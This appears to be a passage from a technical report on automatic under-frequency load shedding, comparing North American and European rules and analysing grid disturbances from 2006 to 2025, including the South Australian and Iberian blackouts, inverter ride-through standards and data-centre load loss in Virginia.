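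| Largest single step | 10% | 15% | 10% | 12% |

The target rises in a straight line as frequency falls from the starting level to the final level. In continental Europe, the target at 48.5 Hz is 25% of load, and a country may have between 18% and 32% set to disconnect by that point. These are percentages of net demand, as in NPCC's scheme. Operators may add further steps below the final level.

Grid operators must avoid adding deliberate delay to the time the relays and breakers need to operate. *Demand disconnection and demand reconnection*, an article of the EU's separate code on connecting demand, requires relays that can act within 150 milliseconds and be set anywhere from 47 to 50 Hz. NPCC, by contrast, requires a short deliberate delay.

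European operators must also use other resources before they disconnect ordinary customers. Storage that is drawing power, such as a pumped-storage plant filling its reservoir, must first switch to generating or disconnect. Operators may shed some load early based on how fast frequency is falling, the method that Berdy distrusted, but only while frequency is above the normal starting threshold and falling faster than the grid's reference incident would cause. They must justify the measure to the regulator in a report.

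In the European Union, each company must test its load-shedding relays, but the European Commission let each country set the interval. In North America, the PRC-005 standard covers these tests.

### Which kind of rule works better

PRC-006 is a performance rule, which sets a required result and lets the planner choose how to achieve it, whereas the European annex is prescriptive and specifies the method. A calculation shows how schemes can comply with every number in the annex and still produce very different results.

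Suppose a scheme in continental Europe sheds 5% of load at 49.0 Hz and another 8% at each of 48.8, 48.6, 48.4, 48.2 and 48.0 Hz. It has six steps, none is larger than 10%, and the total is 45%, exactly as the annex asks. The relays and breakers together take 0.15 s. An island with the same 10,000 MW of load and 7,500 MW of generation as before separates from the grid, this time at 50 Hz. With the earlier simplifications, the result depends heavily on inertia:

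| Inertia constant | Lowest frequency | Load shed | Rise in frequency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 4 s | 48.35 Hz | 29% | 0.3 Hz per second |
| H = 2 s | 48.09 Hz | 37% | 2.0 Hz per second |
| H = 1 s | 47.46 Hz | 45% | 6.7 Hz per second |

All three islands are 25% short of generation. In the island with an inertia constant of H = 1 s, frequency falls past all six thresholds before the first breaker opens, so the relays shed almost twice as much load as necessary. Frequency then rises so fast that governors have little time to respond before generators trip. A simulation of this island would show the problem in advance, but the annex does not require one.

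The European percentages are also shares of a country's total load, so an island that covers only part of a country may have a much larger or smaller share of its load on armed feeders than the national figure. The American rule applies its test to the programme island by island.

The figures in the annex draw on an internal study by the grid operators' experts. *Emergency and Restoration*, an account by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reports that the drafters used this study to complete the article on load shedding in December 2014. The article and annex give the settings but not the shortage that the scheme should survive, so a later reader cannot check from them whether the settings still suit a grid with less inertia.

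Prescribed settings have advantages, though. An inspector can check a relay's settings against the table in minutes, without trusting a model. All countries in a synchronous area start shedding load at a similar frequency and shed similar shares, so none can leave the burden to its neighbours. A planner cannot meet the standard by choosing a convenient island or an optimistic model of the generators.

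A performance rule suits a continent with more varied grids. In an order on the south-eastern standard, FERC (2020) recounts NERC's argument that planning areas there differ in their networks, their types of load and generation, and their original design criteria. A single table of settings might be wasteful in one area and too weak in another. A performance rule can also stay the same while the grid changes, because each new simulation uses the current generators and loads. However, the rule requires expert work every five years, and outsiders find the result hard to check.

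North America uses both methods. NPCC's table of thresholds and block sizes, described earlier, applies in addition to PRC-006. NERC's petition for the NPCC standard, available on omb.report, describes its requirements as more stringent and specific than the continent-wide ones. Some power companies opposed such regional rules while FERC was considering the national one. PSEG, a New Jersey company, argued that a coordinator whose area crossed a regional border might have to follow two different standards. This is a fair objection to inconsistent settings, but it does not weaken the case for combining the two methods. Simulation can show whether the settings are adequate, and inspectors can check those settings in the substation.

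### The parts of a testable rule

PRC-006 has eight parts that together let an auditor decide whether a company has complied:

| Part | In PRC-006 | Why the rule needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured variable | Frequency, and the ratio of voltage to frequency | Different people can measure it and get the same answer |
| Design event | A shortage of up to 25% of load in each identified island | A company cannot choose an easier disturbance |
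| Performance envelope | The curves in Attachment 1 and the limits on the voltage ratio | It separates a pass from a fail |
| Test method | Dynamic simulation, including generator trip settings and automatic reconnection | The test must include equipment that could make the result worse |
| Interval | A design assessment at least every five years and a database update every year | A programme that once passed may fail after the grid changes |
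| Evidence | Dated models, results, relay settings and feeder loads | An auditor can check compliance without waiting for a blackout |
| Named duty holder | Planning coordinators for the design, relay owners for the tripping, transmission owners for voltage control | Each failure has someone who must answer for it |
| Review after events | An assessment within one year and, if it finds deficiencies, a new design assessment within two | Real disturbances expose errors in the models |

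A prescriptive rule does not need a design event or a performance envelope, because compliance is judged by the settings themselves. Whoever writes the rule must therefore work out beforehand which disturbance the settings can contain, and repeat that work whenever the grid changes enough to make the old answer wrong.

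## How load shedding performed in real disturbances from 2006 to 2021

Four disturbances in Europe and Australia between 2006 and 2021 triggered large-scale automatic load shedding. In three of them, the relays stopped the fall in frequency and most customers kept their power, but in the fourth, all of South Australia lost power.

| | Western Europe, 2006 | South Australia, 2016 | Great Britain, 2019 | Spain and Portugal, 2021 |
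|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial shortage | 8,940 MW, about 5% of demand | Roughly 900 MW, about half of demand | 1,131 MW, about 4% of demand | About 2,450 MW |
| Speed of the fall | Up to 0.15 Hz per second | About 6 Hz per second | About 0.13 Hz per second | About 0.6 Hz per second |
| Lowest frequency | About 49 Hz | Below 47 Hz | Just under 48.8 Hz | 48.68 Hz |
| Customers' load shed | About 16,700 MW | Too late to stop the fall | 892–973 MW | About 4,300 MW |

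All four grids run at 50 Hz.

### Europe, 4 November 2006

The European disturbance began when E.ON Netz, a German grid operator, switched off a double 380-kilovolt line at the request of a shipyard. The *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, the association of continental grid operators, found that E.ON Netz had brought the work forward by three hours without calculating whether the grid could survive another failure. Much of the power moved to a line between the substations of Landesbergen and Wehrendorf. E.ON Netz's relay at one end would trip this line at 3,000 amperes, but a neighbouring operator's relay at the other end would trip it at 2,100. E.ON Netz said its dispatchers had not known the lower figure, but the neighbouring operator said it had supplied that figure to E.ON Netz.

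At 10:10 p.m. the dispatchers changed the connections inside the Landesbergen substation without first simulating the change. They expected the current to fall by about 80 amperes, but it rose by 67. The line tripped, others followed, and about 15 seconds later the continental grid had split into three islands.

The western island, which stretched from Portugal to parts of Germany and Croatia, lost 8,940 MW of imports. Frequency fell to about 49 Hz in roughly ten seconds, slowly enough for the relays to respond. Under UCTE's rules, shedding was to start at 49 Hz and disconnect 10% to 20% of consumption in steps. The share actually disconnected ranged from 3% in the Netherlands to 19% in Portugal. National plans differed, and some relays' frequency measurements could be off by as much as 0.15 Hz. Because frequency only just reached the threshold, some relays acted and others did not.

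In total, operators and relays cut off about 16,700 MW of customer demand and 1,600 MW of pumps at storage plants. This was about twice the lost imports, because some 10,900 MW of generation inside the island had also tripped, nearly half of it wind power. A load-shedding programme needs customers to be disconnected before generators. But wind farms and small heat-and-power plants on local networks usually had to stay connected only down to 49.5 Hz, so many disconnected before the first customers did.

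More than 15 million households lost power. Frequency returned to normal within about 20 minutes, after operators started 16,800 MW of their 18,500 MW of reserve generation. The three islands were reconnected 38 minutes after the split. Some local companies slowed the recovery by restoring power to customers while frequency was still low.

The north-eastern island instead had a surplus of more than 10,000 MW, which raised its frequency to about 51.4 Hz. Wind farms tripped, bringing the frequency down, but began to reconnect automatically a few minutes later. Operators in Poland and the Czech Republic cut the output of their thermal plants to offset the returning wind power. The resulting flows overloaded one Czech line by 40%, and UCTE saw a real danger that the island would split again.

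UCTE recommended that generators on local networks, including existing ones, meet the same frequency requirements as large power stations. It also told grid operators to allow for generator trips in their load-shedding plans. According to CEENERGYNEWS, a trade publication, the lessons of 2006 led to binding European rules. These include the load-shedding table described in the previous section.

### South Australia, 28 September 2016

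South Australia depended on one main link to the rest of the eastern Australian grid, the Heywood Interconnector. On 28 September 2016, a storm with tornadoes brought down several transmission lines and caused a series of voltage dips. According to the Australian Energy Market Operator's final report, *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), some wind farms had a setting that limited how many dips they would ride through in a short time. Nine wind farms cut their output by a total of 456 MW in less than seven seconds, eight of them because they had reached this limit. Imports over the interconnector surged to fill the gap until its protection system disconnected it.

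The state was then short of about half its supply, and frequency fell at about 6 Hz per second. Load shedding in Australia starts at 49 Hz, and generators may disconnect at 47 Hz. At that speed, frequency drops from one level to the other in a third of a second. A scheme with NPCC's 0.3 s from threshold to disconnection would have shed its first block at about 47.2 Hz. According to ABC News' *AEMO releases final report into SA blackout* (2017), frequency changed too rapidly for the shedding scheme to work, and the entire system collapsed. About 850,000 customers lost power.

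The state had lost the interconnector unexpectedly before, six times in 17 years by AEMO's count. AEMO compared the blackout with three of those events and identified the key difference as much lower inertia in 2016, because fewer conventional generators were running. Seven months before the blackout, AEMO and ElectraNet had warned in *Renewable Energy Integration in South Australia* (2016) that the state was becoming more susceptible to rapid changes in frequency if it separated. Putting more customers on the relays would not have solved this problem, since the relays already had too little time to disconnect the customers they controlled.

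The reforms therefore went beyond load shedding. The AEMC, which makes the rules of Australia's electricity market, introduced requirements on inertia, emergency frequency control and system strength (the grid's ability to hold its voltage steady). ElectraNet, which owns the state's high-voltage lines, installed a scheme that acts before frequency falls. When it detects a dangerous surge on the interconnector, it discharges batteries and, if necessary, sheds about 200 MW of customer load to keep the link from tripping.

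### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

At 4:52 p.m. on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The line's relays cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, which is routine. But the Hornsea offshore wind farm became unstable and cut its output by 737 MW, and a 244 MW steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant tripped. The fault also disconnected about 150 MW of small generators. National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) puts the total loss at 1,131 MW. The company, which balanced the British grid, had reserve to cover only 1,000 MW.

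National Grid ESO estimated the stored energy on the grid at 210,000 megawatt-seconds. By the inertia formula, the initial rate of fall was:

(50 ÷ 2) × 1,131 ÷ 210,000 ≈ 0.135 Hz per second

This small excess over the planned loss mattered because many older generators on local networks had relays that disconnected them when frequency changed by 0.125 Hz per second. The relays were there because a rapid change can mean that a fault has cut the local network off from the grid, and a generator that keeps running there can endanger people. A loss of 1,000 MW would have changed frequency by 0.119 Hz per second. The actual loss pushed the rate above the relays' limit, and at least another 350 MW disconnected.

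Reserves stopped the fall at 49.1 Hz after 25 seconds, and frequency began to recover. Then a gas turbine at Little Barford tripped, removing 210 MW of generation, and protection set to act at 49 Hz disconnected about 200 MW more. Frequency fell below 48.8 Hz, and the first stage of load shedding operated 76 seconds after the lightning strike.

That stage should have disconnected about 5% of demand. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the British energy regulator, puts the amount actually disconnected at 892 MW, or about 4%, while National Grid ESO gives 931 MW. As in 2006, frequency fell only just below the threshold, and some relays did not act because the difference was within their permitted margin of error. One company in Scotland disconnected 22 MW by mistake because its relays had the wrong setting.

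The stage still stopped the fall in frequency, which rose back above 48.8 Hz within 0.2 seconds and reached 50 Hz within five minutes of the lightning. About 1.15 million customers lost power, and all had it back within 45 minutes. Two distribution companies reconnected customers without waiting for National Grid ESO's instruction, which could have made frequency fall again. They later agreed to pay £1.5 million between them, and the owners of Hornsea and Little Barford agreed to pay £4.5 million each.

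The disconnected feeders supplied two hospitals, Newcastle airport and some water pumping stations. Backup generators started at the hospitals and the airport, but not automatically at the pumping stations, and several thousand people had trouble with their water supply. British rules did not require companies to spare such sites, and Ofgem accepted that sparing them would often be impractical because a relay disconnects a whole area. But it expected companies to consider how to keep critical sites out of the early stages of load shedding.

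Most of the disruption to the railways came from trains shutting themselves down rather than from load shedding. Ofgem counted 29 trains that did so when frequency fell below 49 Hz, although the overhead lines still had power. A technician had to visit 22 of them. The stranded trains blocked routes into two of London's main stations, and 371 services were cancelled across the network. Rail services were disrupted even though the grid was preserved, because the trains' own protection had narrower limits than the grid's.

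It is less clear whether customers had to lose power at all. Ofgem found that the companies paid to supply reserve within ten seconds delivered 17% less than they should have, but doubted that full delivery would have prevented the shedding. MacIver et al. (2021), in *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system frequency event*, simulated alternatives and found that better reserves, or small generators with up-to-date protection settings, could have prevented the shedding. Both findings can be true, because better reserves could mean more or faster reserves than National Grid ESO had bought.

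Ofgem asked for a "fundamental review" of the load-shedding scheme and a faster programme for changing small generators' settings. National Grid ESO and a distribution company later commissioned a study of alternative designs.

### Feeders that generate as well as consume

Load shedding can also reduce demand on the grid by less than the amount disconnected. In the British disturbance, the relays disconnected about 900 MW, but demand on the high-voltage grid fell by only 350 MW.

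Rooftop solar panels and other small generators often share a feeder with customers. Suppose the customers on a feeder use 10 MW and their solar panels produce 6 MW, so the feeder draws 4 MW from the grid. When a relay disconnects the feeder, the panels also shut down, because their electronics are designed to stop when the grid supply disappears. All the customers lose power, but the shortage shrinks by only 4 MW. If the panels produce 12 MW, the feeder sends 2 MW to the grid, and disconnecting it makes the shortage worse.

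National Grid identified this weakness in the British scheme, whose relays sit at a higher voltage than much of the small-scale generation. However, the 2019 figures do not show how much of the missing relief it caused. Ofgem describes its 892 MW as net demand, which should already allow for generation on the disconnected feeders. If so, about 550 MW of other generation must have stopped at about the same time for another reason. An interim government review, *GB Power System* (2019), reports 973 MW disconnected and about 600 MW of small generation lost, but leaves open whether load shedding or another mechanism caused the loss. Ofgem suspected that some generators had internal settings that neither their owners nor the distribution companies knew about.

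Engineers can prevent the worst case with a relay that measures the direction of the flow and does not trip while the feeder is exporting power. Suppose three feeders each serve 10 MW of customers, with 2, 6 and 12 MW of solar output:

| | Customers' demand cut off | Relief to the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Trip all three feeders | 30 MW | 8 + 4 − 2 = 10 MW |
| Block the exporting feeder | 20 MW | 8 + 4 = 12 MW |

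Blocking the trip gives the grid more relief and spares a third of the customers. SA Power Networks, South Australia's distribution company, has adopted this method, which it calls "dynamic arming". But the middle feeder still trips, cutting off 10 MW of customers for 4 MW of relief. On a sunny day, many feeders may export at once, leaving the programme too little load to shed unless the company puts more feeders on the relays.

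Some of the British generators that load shedding disconnected were also being paid to provide reserve, which was meant to make further shedding unnecessary. Ofgem wanted the review to cover this overlap.

### Spain and Portugal, 24 July 2021

On 24 July 2021 a wildfire in southern France burned beneath two parallel 400-kilovolt circuits that helped supply Spain. The French fire service knew about the lines but did not tell RTE, the grid operator, about the fire. According to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 24 July 2021* (2021), the first circuit tripped at 4:33 p.m., and within two minutes the French and Spanish operators had ordered exports to Spain cut from 2,500 to 1,200 MW. The second circuit tripped before the cut took effect. This overloaded a line farther west, which tripped at 4:36:37. The French and Spanish grids then fell out of step, and protection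 designed for that situation opened the remaining ties within four seconds.

Spain and Portugal had been importing about 2,450 MW. Frequency fell at about 0.6 Hz per second on average, four times as fast as in 2006 but a tenth of the South Australian rate. In one place it briefly fell at more than 1 Hz per second. Generators totaling 3,764 MW then disconnected, which made the shortage worse, as in the earlier European split.

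All the pumped-storage plants that were drawing power shut down, which removed about 2,300 MW of demand. The first two stages of load shedding then disconnected 3,561 MW in Spain and 680 MW in Portugal, and the first stage disconnected 65 MW in a small part of France. ENTSO-E also gives a total of 4,872 MW for the peninsula, which may include customers who lost power unintentionally. Frequency stopped falling at 48.68 Hz, before any later stage operated.

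Operators restored power to customers in steps of at most 200 MW as frequency recovered, and reconnected the peninsula to France at 5:09 p.m., 33 minutes after the split. The two frequencies still differed by about 0.2 Hz, so power swung back and forth across the border for half a minute before it settled.

ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, concluded in its *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) that the defence plans had worked properly. It attributed the incident to the missing message from the fire service and asked grid operators to improve how they identify environmental risks. It also called for checks that small generators comply with the requirement to stay connected, much as UCTE had done after 2006. In 2025 the defence plans activated again, but frequency in Spain and Portugal still collapsed (ENTSO-E, 2026).

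### Whether stopping small blackouts makes large ones likelier

The physicists Benjamin Carreras and David Newman, the engineer Ian Dobson and several colleagues have argued that stopping small blackouts can make large ones more frequent over the long run. If they are right, a defence could work every time it operated and still make the grid more dangerous.

Their argument begins with the sizes of past blackouts. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (2004), Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole analysed 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998, about one every 13 days. Large blackouts were rarer than small ones, but not nearly as rare as they would be if sizes followed a bell curve. Over much of the range, the data roughly fit a power law:

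probability density ∝ 1 ÷ sizeᵃ, with *a* between 1 and 2

If *a* = 1.5, blackouts of 1,000 to 2,000 MW are about 3.2 times rarer than blackouts of 100 to 200 MW but ten times as big, so in total they account for about 3.2 times as much lost load. If *a* = 2, both groups account for the same amount. Either way, a policy that removes only small blackouts leaves much of the damage in place.

To explain this pattern, the researchers built a computer model called OPA, after the initials of their institutions. Each simulated day, demand varies at random around a level that grows by about 1.8% a year, and a few lines may fail by chance. The program calculates the flows on the remaining lines and adjusts generation, shedding load only if it cannot otherwise stay within the limits. Each overloaded line then has a set probability of failing, and the program repeats the calculation until no more lines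 fail. After a blackout, the lines involved get more capacity. Over many simulated years, these upgrades come to offset the strain from growing demand, and the blackouts then have a range of sizes similar to that of real ones.

In *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2007), Dobson, Carreras, Lynch and Newman used the OPA model to simulate a standard network of 118 substations. They prevented overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than 30 were overloaded, as if operators had become very good at resolving small problems. Small failures became less common, but once the network had settled into its new balance, large blackouts were more common than before. In the model, failures lead to upgrades, so fewer small failures mean fewer upgrades, and the grid runs closer to its limits until a disturbance is too big to suppress.

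Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009), examined 211 American blackouts and found a power law plausible for their sizes. But the fit covered only the largest 59 or so, and they could not rule out alternatives such as a log-normal distribution, in which extreme sizes are rarer. Hines, Apt and Talukdar, in *Large Blackouts in North America* (2009), found stronger support for the power law, and also found that large blackouts in the United States had not become less frequent since 1984, despite decades of work on reliability. OPA would predict this, but ageing equipment or more severe storms could produce the same trend.

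A bigger uncertainty is whether real grids behave like the model in the long run. Dobson and colleagues called it an open question how close grids are to the balance that OPA assumes. In 2013 Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Degala compared OPA with records from the Western grid, using a network of 1,553 substations. Such a comparison can show that the model produces realistic blackouts, but nobody has tested on a real grid whether suppressing small ones would have the predicted effect.

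OPA also calculates flows on lines but not frequency, so it contains no under-frequency relays. Dobson and colleagues tested a mitigation that prevents small failures, whereas load shedding deliberately causes a blackout that everyone notices. In Britain, a 45-minute loss of supply led to several investigations, £10.5 million in payments and a review of the rules. The pressure to repair the grid clearly remained, though in the model it disappears along with small failures. Rules that require a new design study every five years also prompt repairs even without a blackout.

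The four disturbances can show whether load shedding stopped a particular fall in frequency, but not whether it makes large blackouts more or less common over decades. Answering that second question would require many more events and a way to estimate how the same grids would have developed without load shedding.

Small generators disconnected too early in the disturbances of 2006, 2019 and 2021, although UCTE had recommended a remedy after the first. The problem may have persisted because it seemed less urgent each time load shedding worked. A simpler explanation is that the generators were numerous, often unlicensed and hard to inspect, so changing their settings would have been slow anyway.

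The South Australian collapse gives less support to the argument that operators take more risk because load shedding has worked before. The grid had survived earlier separations, but AEMO attributed the different outcome in 2016 to the loss of inertia as other sources replaced conventional generators. Its explanation does not depend on operators having taken more risk. UCTE did find that European operators were running their grid ever closer to its limits, but it blamed growing cross-border trade, wind power and the difficulty of building new lines.

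## Inverters, the Iberian blackout of 2025 and data centres that disconnect together

In the disturbances of 2006, 2019 and 2021, small generators disconnected to protect themselves and deepened an existing shortage. Solar farms, wind farms and data centres can also start a disturbance by disconnecting. They connect to the grid through power electronics that respond within milliseconds, and many use similar settings. A brief dip in voltage can therefore make hundreds of devices act at the same moment, even though each is working as its owner intends.

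### Solar plants in the Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut wildfire burned through the Cajon Pass in southern California, where several important transmission lines cross the mountains. The fire caused 15 faults on these lines that day, and relays cleared them. But during one fault, at 11:45 a.m., solar plants stopped supplying nearly 1,200 MW, about the output of a large nuclear unit, even though all of them were still connected to the grid.

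NERC and WECC investigated and found two main causes. Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts to alternating current in step with the grid by constantly measuring the grid's voltage wave. The fault briefly distorted that wave. Although the true frequency had hardly changed, inverters supplying about 700 MW calculated a frequency below 57 Hz and tripped at once. Unlike load-shedding relays, these inverters had no delay to rule out a false reading.

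Inverters supplying about another 450 MW paused when voltage fell below about 90% of normal, a response engineers call momentary cessation. The pause protects the electronics and costs the owner little, because the plant soon returns to full output. But it removes power from the grid just when voltage is already low.

The danger comes from plants having the same settings. Suppose a region has 100 plants of 40 MW, and each has a 2% chance of tripping unnecessarily during a fault. If they trip independently, the region will lose ten or more in only about one fault in 30,000. If all 100 have the same setting and measure the same dip, the region will lose all 4,000 MW in one fault in 50. In both cases each plant trips in 2% of faults and the average loss is 80 MW per fault, so an owner who looks only at one plant's record cannot tell which case applies.

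### The ride-through standard

FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025) notes that the industry had known about the problem since at least 2016, and that NERC had described such behaviour in 12 reports. FERC ordered a binding rule in October 2023. NERC responded with PRC-029-1, which passed only on the fourth industry ballot. FERC approved it on 24 July 2025.

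The standard requires inverter-based plants to "ride through" disturbances, staying connected and continuing to operate. Conventional generators have a separate standard, PRC-024, which limits how their owners may set voltage and frequency protection. NERC argued that inverters need a rule about performance rather than settings because they fail in different ways. A solar plant can have acceptable relay settings and still stop supplying current because of its control software, as happened during the Blue Cut fire.

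PRC-029's curves set how long a plant must ride through a given level of voltage or frequency. A hypothetical curve might require a plant to ride through voltages below 50% of normal for one second and below 90% for three seconds. The plant would not be allowed to trip if a fault cut voltage to 30% for a tenth of a second and voltage then stayed at 80% for one second. If voltage stayed at 80% for four seconds, the plant could trip after three.

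The real voltage curves divide this space into regions. Close to normal voltage, the plant must keep delivering the power it was producing before the disturbance, or as much as the sun or wind then allows. Further from normal, it must keep supplying current, and it may pause that current (momentary cessation) only in the most extreme region of the zone. Plants must also stay connected through up to four voltage deviations within ten seconds, but may trip on the fifth. This limits the use of protection settings that count voltage dips and disconnect the plant after a set number, as happened at wind farms in South Australia in 2016.

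The plant must stay connected while frequency is within a similar zone and changes by no more than 5 Hz per second. South Australia's frequency fell faster than that, so even this rule would not have required plants there to stay connected through the final collapse.

The New York State Reliability Council, which sets additional reliability rules for the state, pointed out that the frequency requirement contains no exception for very low voltage. Read literally, the requirement could oblige a plant to ride through zero voltage indefinitely. FERC left the text unchanged and encouraged NERC to use discretion in enforcing it. The Louisiana regulator was concerned that an owner might build a plant that can ride through a disturbance and then program it with settings that make it trip, so it wanted owners to document the settings as well as the design.

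### Which plants may have an exemption

Most of the argument was about exemptions. Requirement R4 lets the owner of a plant already in service when the standard takes effect apply for an exemption, but only from the part of a curve that the plant's hardware cannot meet. The owner has 12 months to apply and must document the limitation. The exemption ends when the owner replaces that hardware. Owners must still make any changes to settings or software that would bring the plant closer to compliance. According to i2X FIRST's *Public Meeting Notes* (2026), they must also tell planners and grid operators about an accepted limitation within 90 days.

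Developers objected that this left out plants they had ordered but not finished. Clean energy trade associations counted 22.1 GW of such projects among their members. In one of their examples, a 600 MW wind farm in Oklahoma would cost an extra $551 million and open up to two years late. A 250 MW solar farm in Ohio would cost an extra $19 million. The developers warned that a rule meant to improve reliability could reduce it by delaying new power stations.

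Offshore wind farms had a separate problem with repeated voltage dips. Many send direct current to a converter on shore. When a fault lowers the voltage there, the converter cannot send all the power to the grid, so a device called a chopper burns the excess as heat. Developers said that a chopper can do this for about two seconds before the link must trip, and then needs between 30 minutes and five hours to cool. Several of the longer dips covered by the standard could exceed that two-second limit if they came in a row, though four ordinary faults of a tenth of a second each would use only 0.4 seconds.

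The Louisiana regulator opposed generous exemptions because grid operators would have to prepare for an unknown number of plants disconnecting in unpredictable ways. NERC replied that without exemptions, owners would have to take plants out of service for refitting or risk breaking the rule. Both arguments are reasonable. A single exempt plant matters little, but plants with the same hardware have the same gap in their protection, so a disturbance that exposes it could trip them together.

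FERC approved the standard and told NERC to consider the unfinished projects and the choppers within 12 months. It also ordered clearer rules on evidence and, later, a report on how the exemptions affect reliability. Henry's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (2026) reports that a new drafting team formed in late 2025. The New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) reports that the team's revision, PRC-029-2, received 88.12% support in a July 2026 ballot. The council voted against it. The revision passed its final ballot on 7 August, and TRC Companies, a consultancy, gave 1 October 2026 as the target date, subject to FERC's approval.

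### Rising voltage in Spain

On 28 April 2025, inverter-based plants helped cause a blackout across all of mainland Spain and Portugal. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that it affected more than 50 million people. Some areas of Spain had no power for up to 16 hours. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), two engineers from unaffected countries led the investigation by a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. The panel published its final report in March 2026.

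On that sunny Monday, Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW. Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth, first mainly within the Iberian Peninsula and then between Iberia and the rest of Europe. Operators stopped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain, both of which reduced the power on each line. A line uses reactive power when heavily loaded but produces a surplus when lightly loaded, so voltage rose.

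The equipment that should have absorbed the surplus did too little. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, lists several reasons:

- **Renewable plants.** Spanish rules had these plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to the real power they generated, whatever the voltage was. A plant generating 100 MW might absorb 20 units. If its output dropped to 60 MW, it would absorb only 12 and leave 8 on the grid, even if voltage was already high.
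- **Conventional plants.** Several did not absorb as much as the operator asked for, and the rules attached no financial penalty to this.
- **Shunt reactors.** These coils absorb reactive power, but Spanish operators switched them by hand. They had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the swings pulled voltage down. At 12:32 p.m. only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected.

Spain's rules also left hardly any margin between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed up to 435. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports a reading of 435.4 kilovolts at one of the early trips, though the loss of generation may already have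 affected that reading.

### Three groups of trips

From 12:32:00 p.m. voltage rose at many points in Spain. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW over the next minute and absorbed less reactive power as they did so. Some rooftop solar panels tripped on high voltage. The homes beneath them then drew more power from the local network, which changed the flows on the transmission lines again. Then larger plants began to trip:

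| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar power near Granada disconnects |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar power near Badajoz disconnects |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar power in five provinces begins to disconnect |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are open |
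| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The Granada plants disconnected because protection tripped a transformer on high voltage. They had been absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose further when they disconnected. This rise pushed other plants over their limits, and each one that tripped left less capacity to absorb reactive power. ENTSO-E describes the event as the first European blackout driven by high voltage.

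The panel found that some plants broke the rules. Some had over-voltage protection with thresholds below the required level, and some had protection that tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a spike pass. But a plant with legal settings could also disconnect at 435 kilovolts, and the operator was allowed to run the grid at that voltage. Better compliance would have kept some plants connected for longer, but it could not have created a margin between the operating and disconnection voltages, because the rules did not require one.

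### Why load shedding could not stop it

The three groups add up to 2,010 MW. By size alone, the peninsula should have been able to cope with this loss, because in July 2021 it lost about three times as much supply and load shedding stopped the fall in frequency. In 2025 the whole system collapsed, even though the relays again acted at the right thresholds and the panel found that the defence plans in both countries had performed as the rules required.

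The gap between supply and demand was the main problem in 2021, but in 2025 it resulted from high voltage, which kept tripping generators while the relays were disconnecting customers. Shedding load can raise voltage further, as cutting exports had done earlier that day. There was also very little time, because frequency started to fall at 12:33:19 and by 12:33:21 the peninsula had no alternating-current connection to the rest of Europe.

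More inertia, which might have helped South Australia in 2016, would not have saved the connection either. When the panel simulated the event with more inertia, Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with the rest of Europe, because the loss of so many generators had weakened the forces that hold the two sides together.

The simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so many of the panel's recommendations concern prevention. The panel wants renewable plants to adjust their reactive power as voltage changes, shunt reactors to switch automatically, Spain to adopt the normal European voltage range, and small solar installations to ride through high voltage.

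For the defence plans themselves, the panel asks for three additions:

- They should detect fast changes in voltage, and dangerous swings, and respond before the existing defences are overwhelmed.
- Load shedding should take account of the solar panels on each feeder, for example by blocking the relay when a feeder is exporting power.
- Operators should be able to see flows down to the level of the feeder, and should rehearse the plans together with distribution companies and power producers.

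The first is the hardest to turn into a rule. When frequency is low, the obvious response is for a relay to disconnect load. High voltage can be corrected in several ways, such as switching in a reactor, disconnecting a capacitor or changing a generator's output, and the right one depends on the location. Power Magazine also notes that the recommendations are voluntary and that the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

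### Data centres in Virginia, July 2024

Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line there and caused a permanent short circuit. Relays cleared the fault in 42 milliseconds. Automatic controls then tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, as they would after a passing lightning strike, but the fault was still there. The two ends made their first attempt together, so there were six short circuits in 82 seconds, including the original.

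NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that each fault lowered voltage in the area to between 25% and 40% of normal, for 66 milliseconds at most. The relays worked correctly and no utility equipment disconnected any customers, but the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres switching to their own backup power.

A data centre has batteries or flywheels that take over the instant the grid's voltage drops. With ordinary batteries, the site usually returns to the grid as soon as voltage recovers, so the grid loses the load only briefly. A flywheel system also starts a diesel engine, and someone usually has to reconnect the site to the grid by hand.

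Many of the data centres also had a control that counted dips. Typically, if it counted three within a minute, it moved the whole site to backup power and kept it there until staff intervened. This is a reasonable precaution for the owner, since repeated dips suggest trouble on the grid, and a few hours of diesel cost far less than an interruption to the computers. In Virginia, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours.

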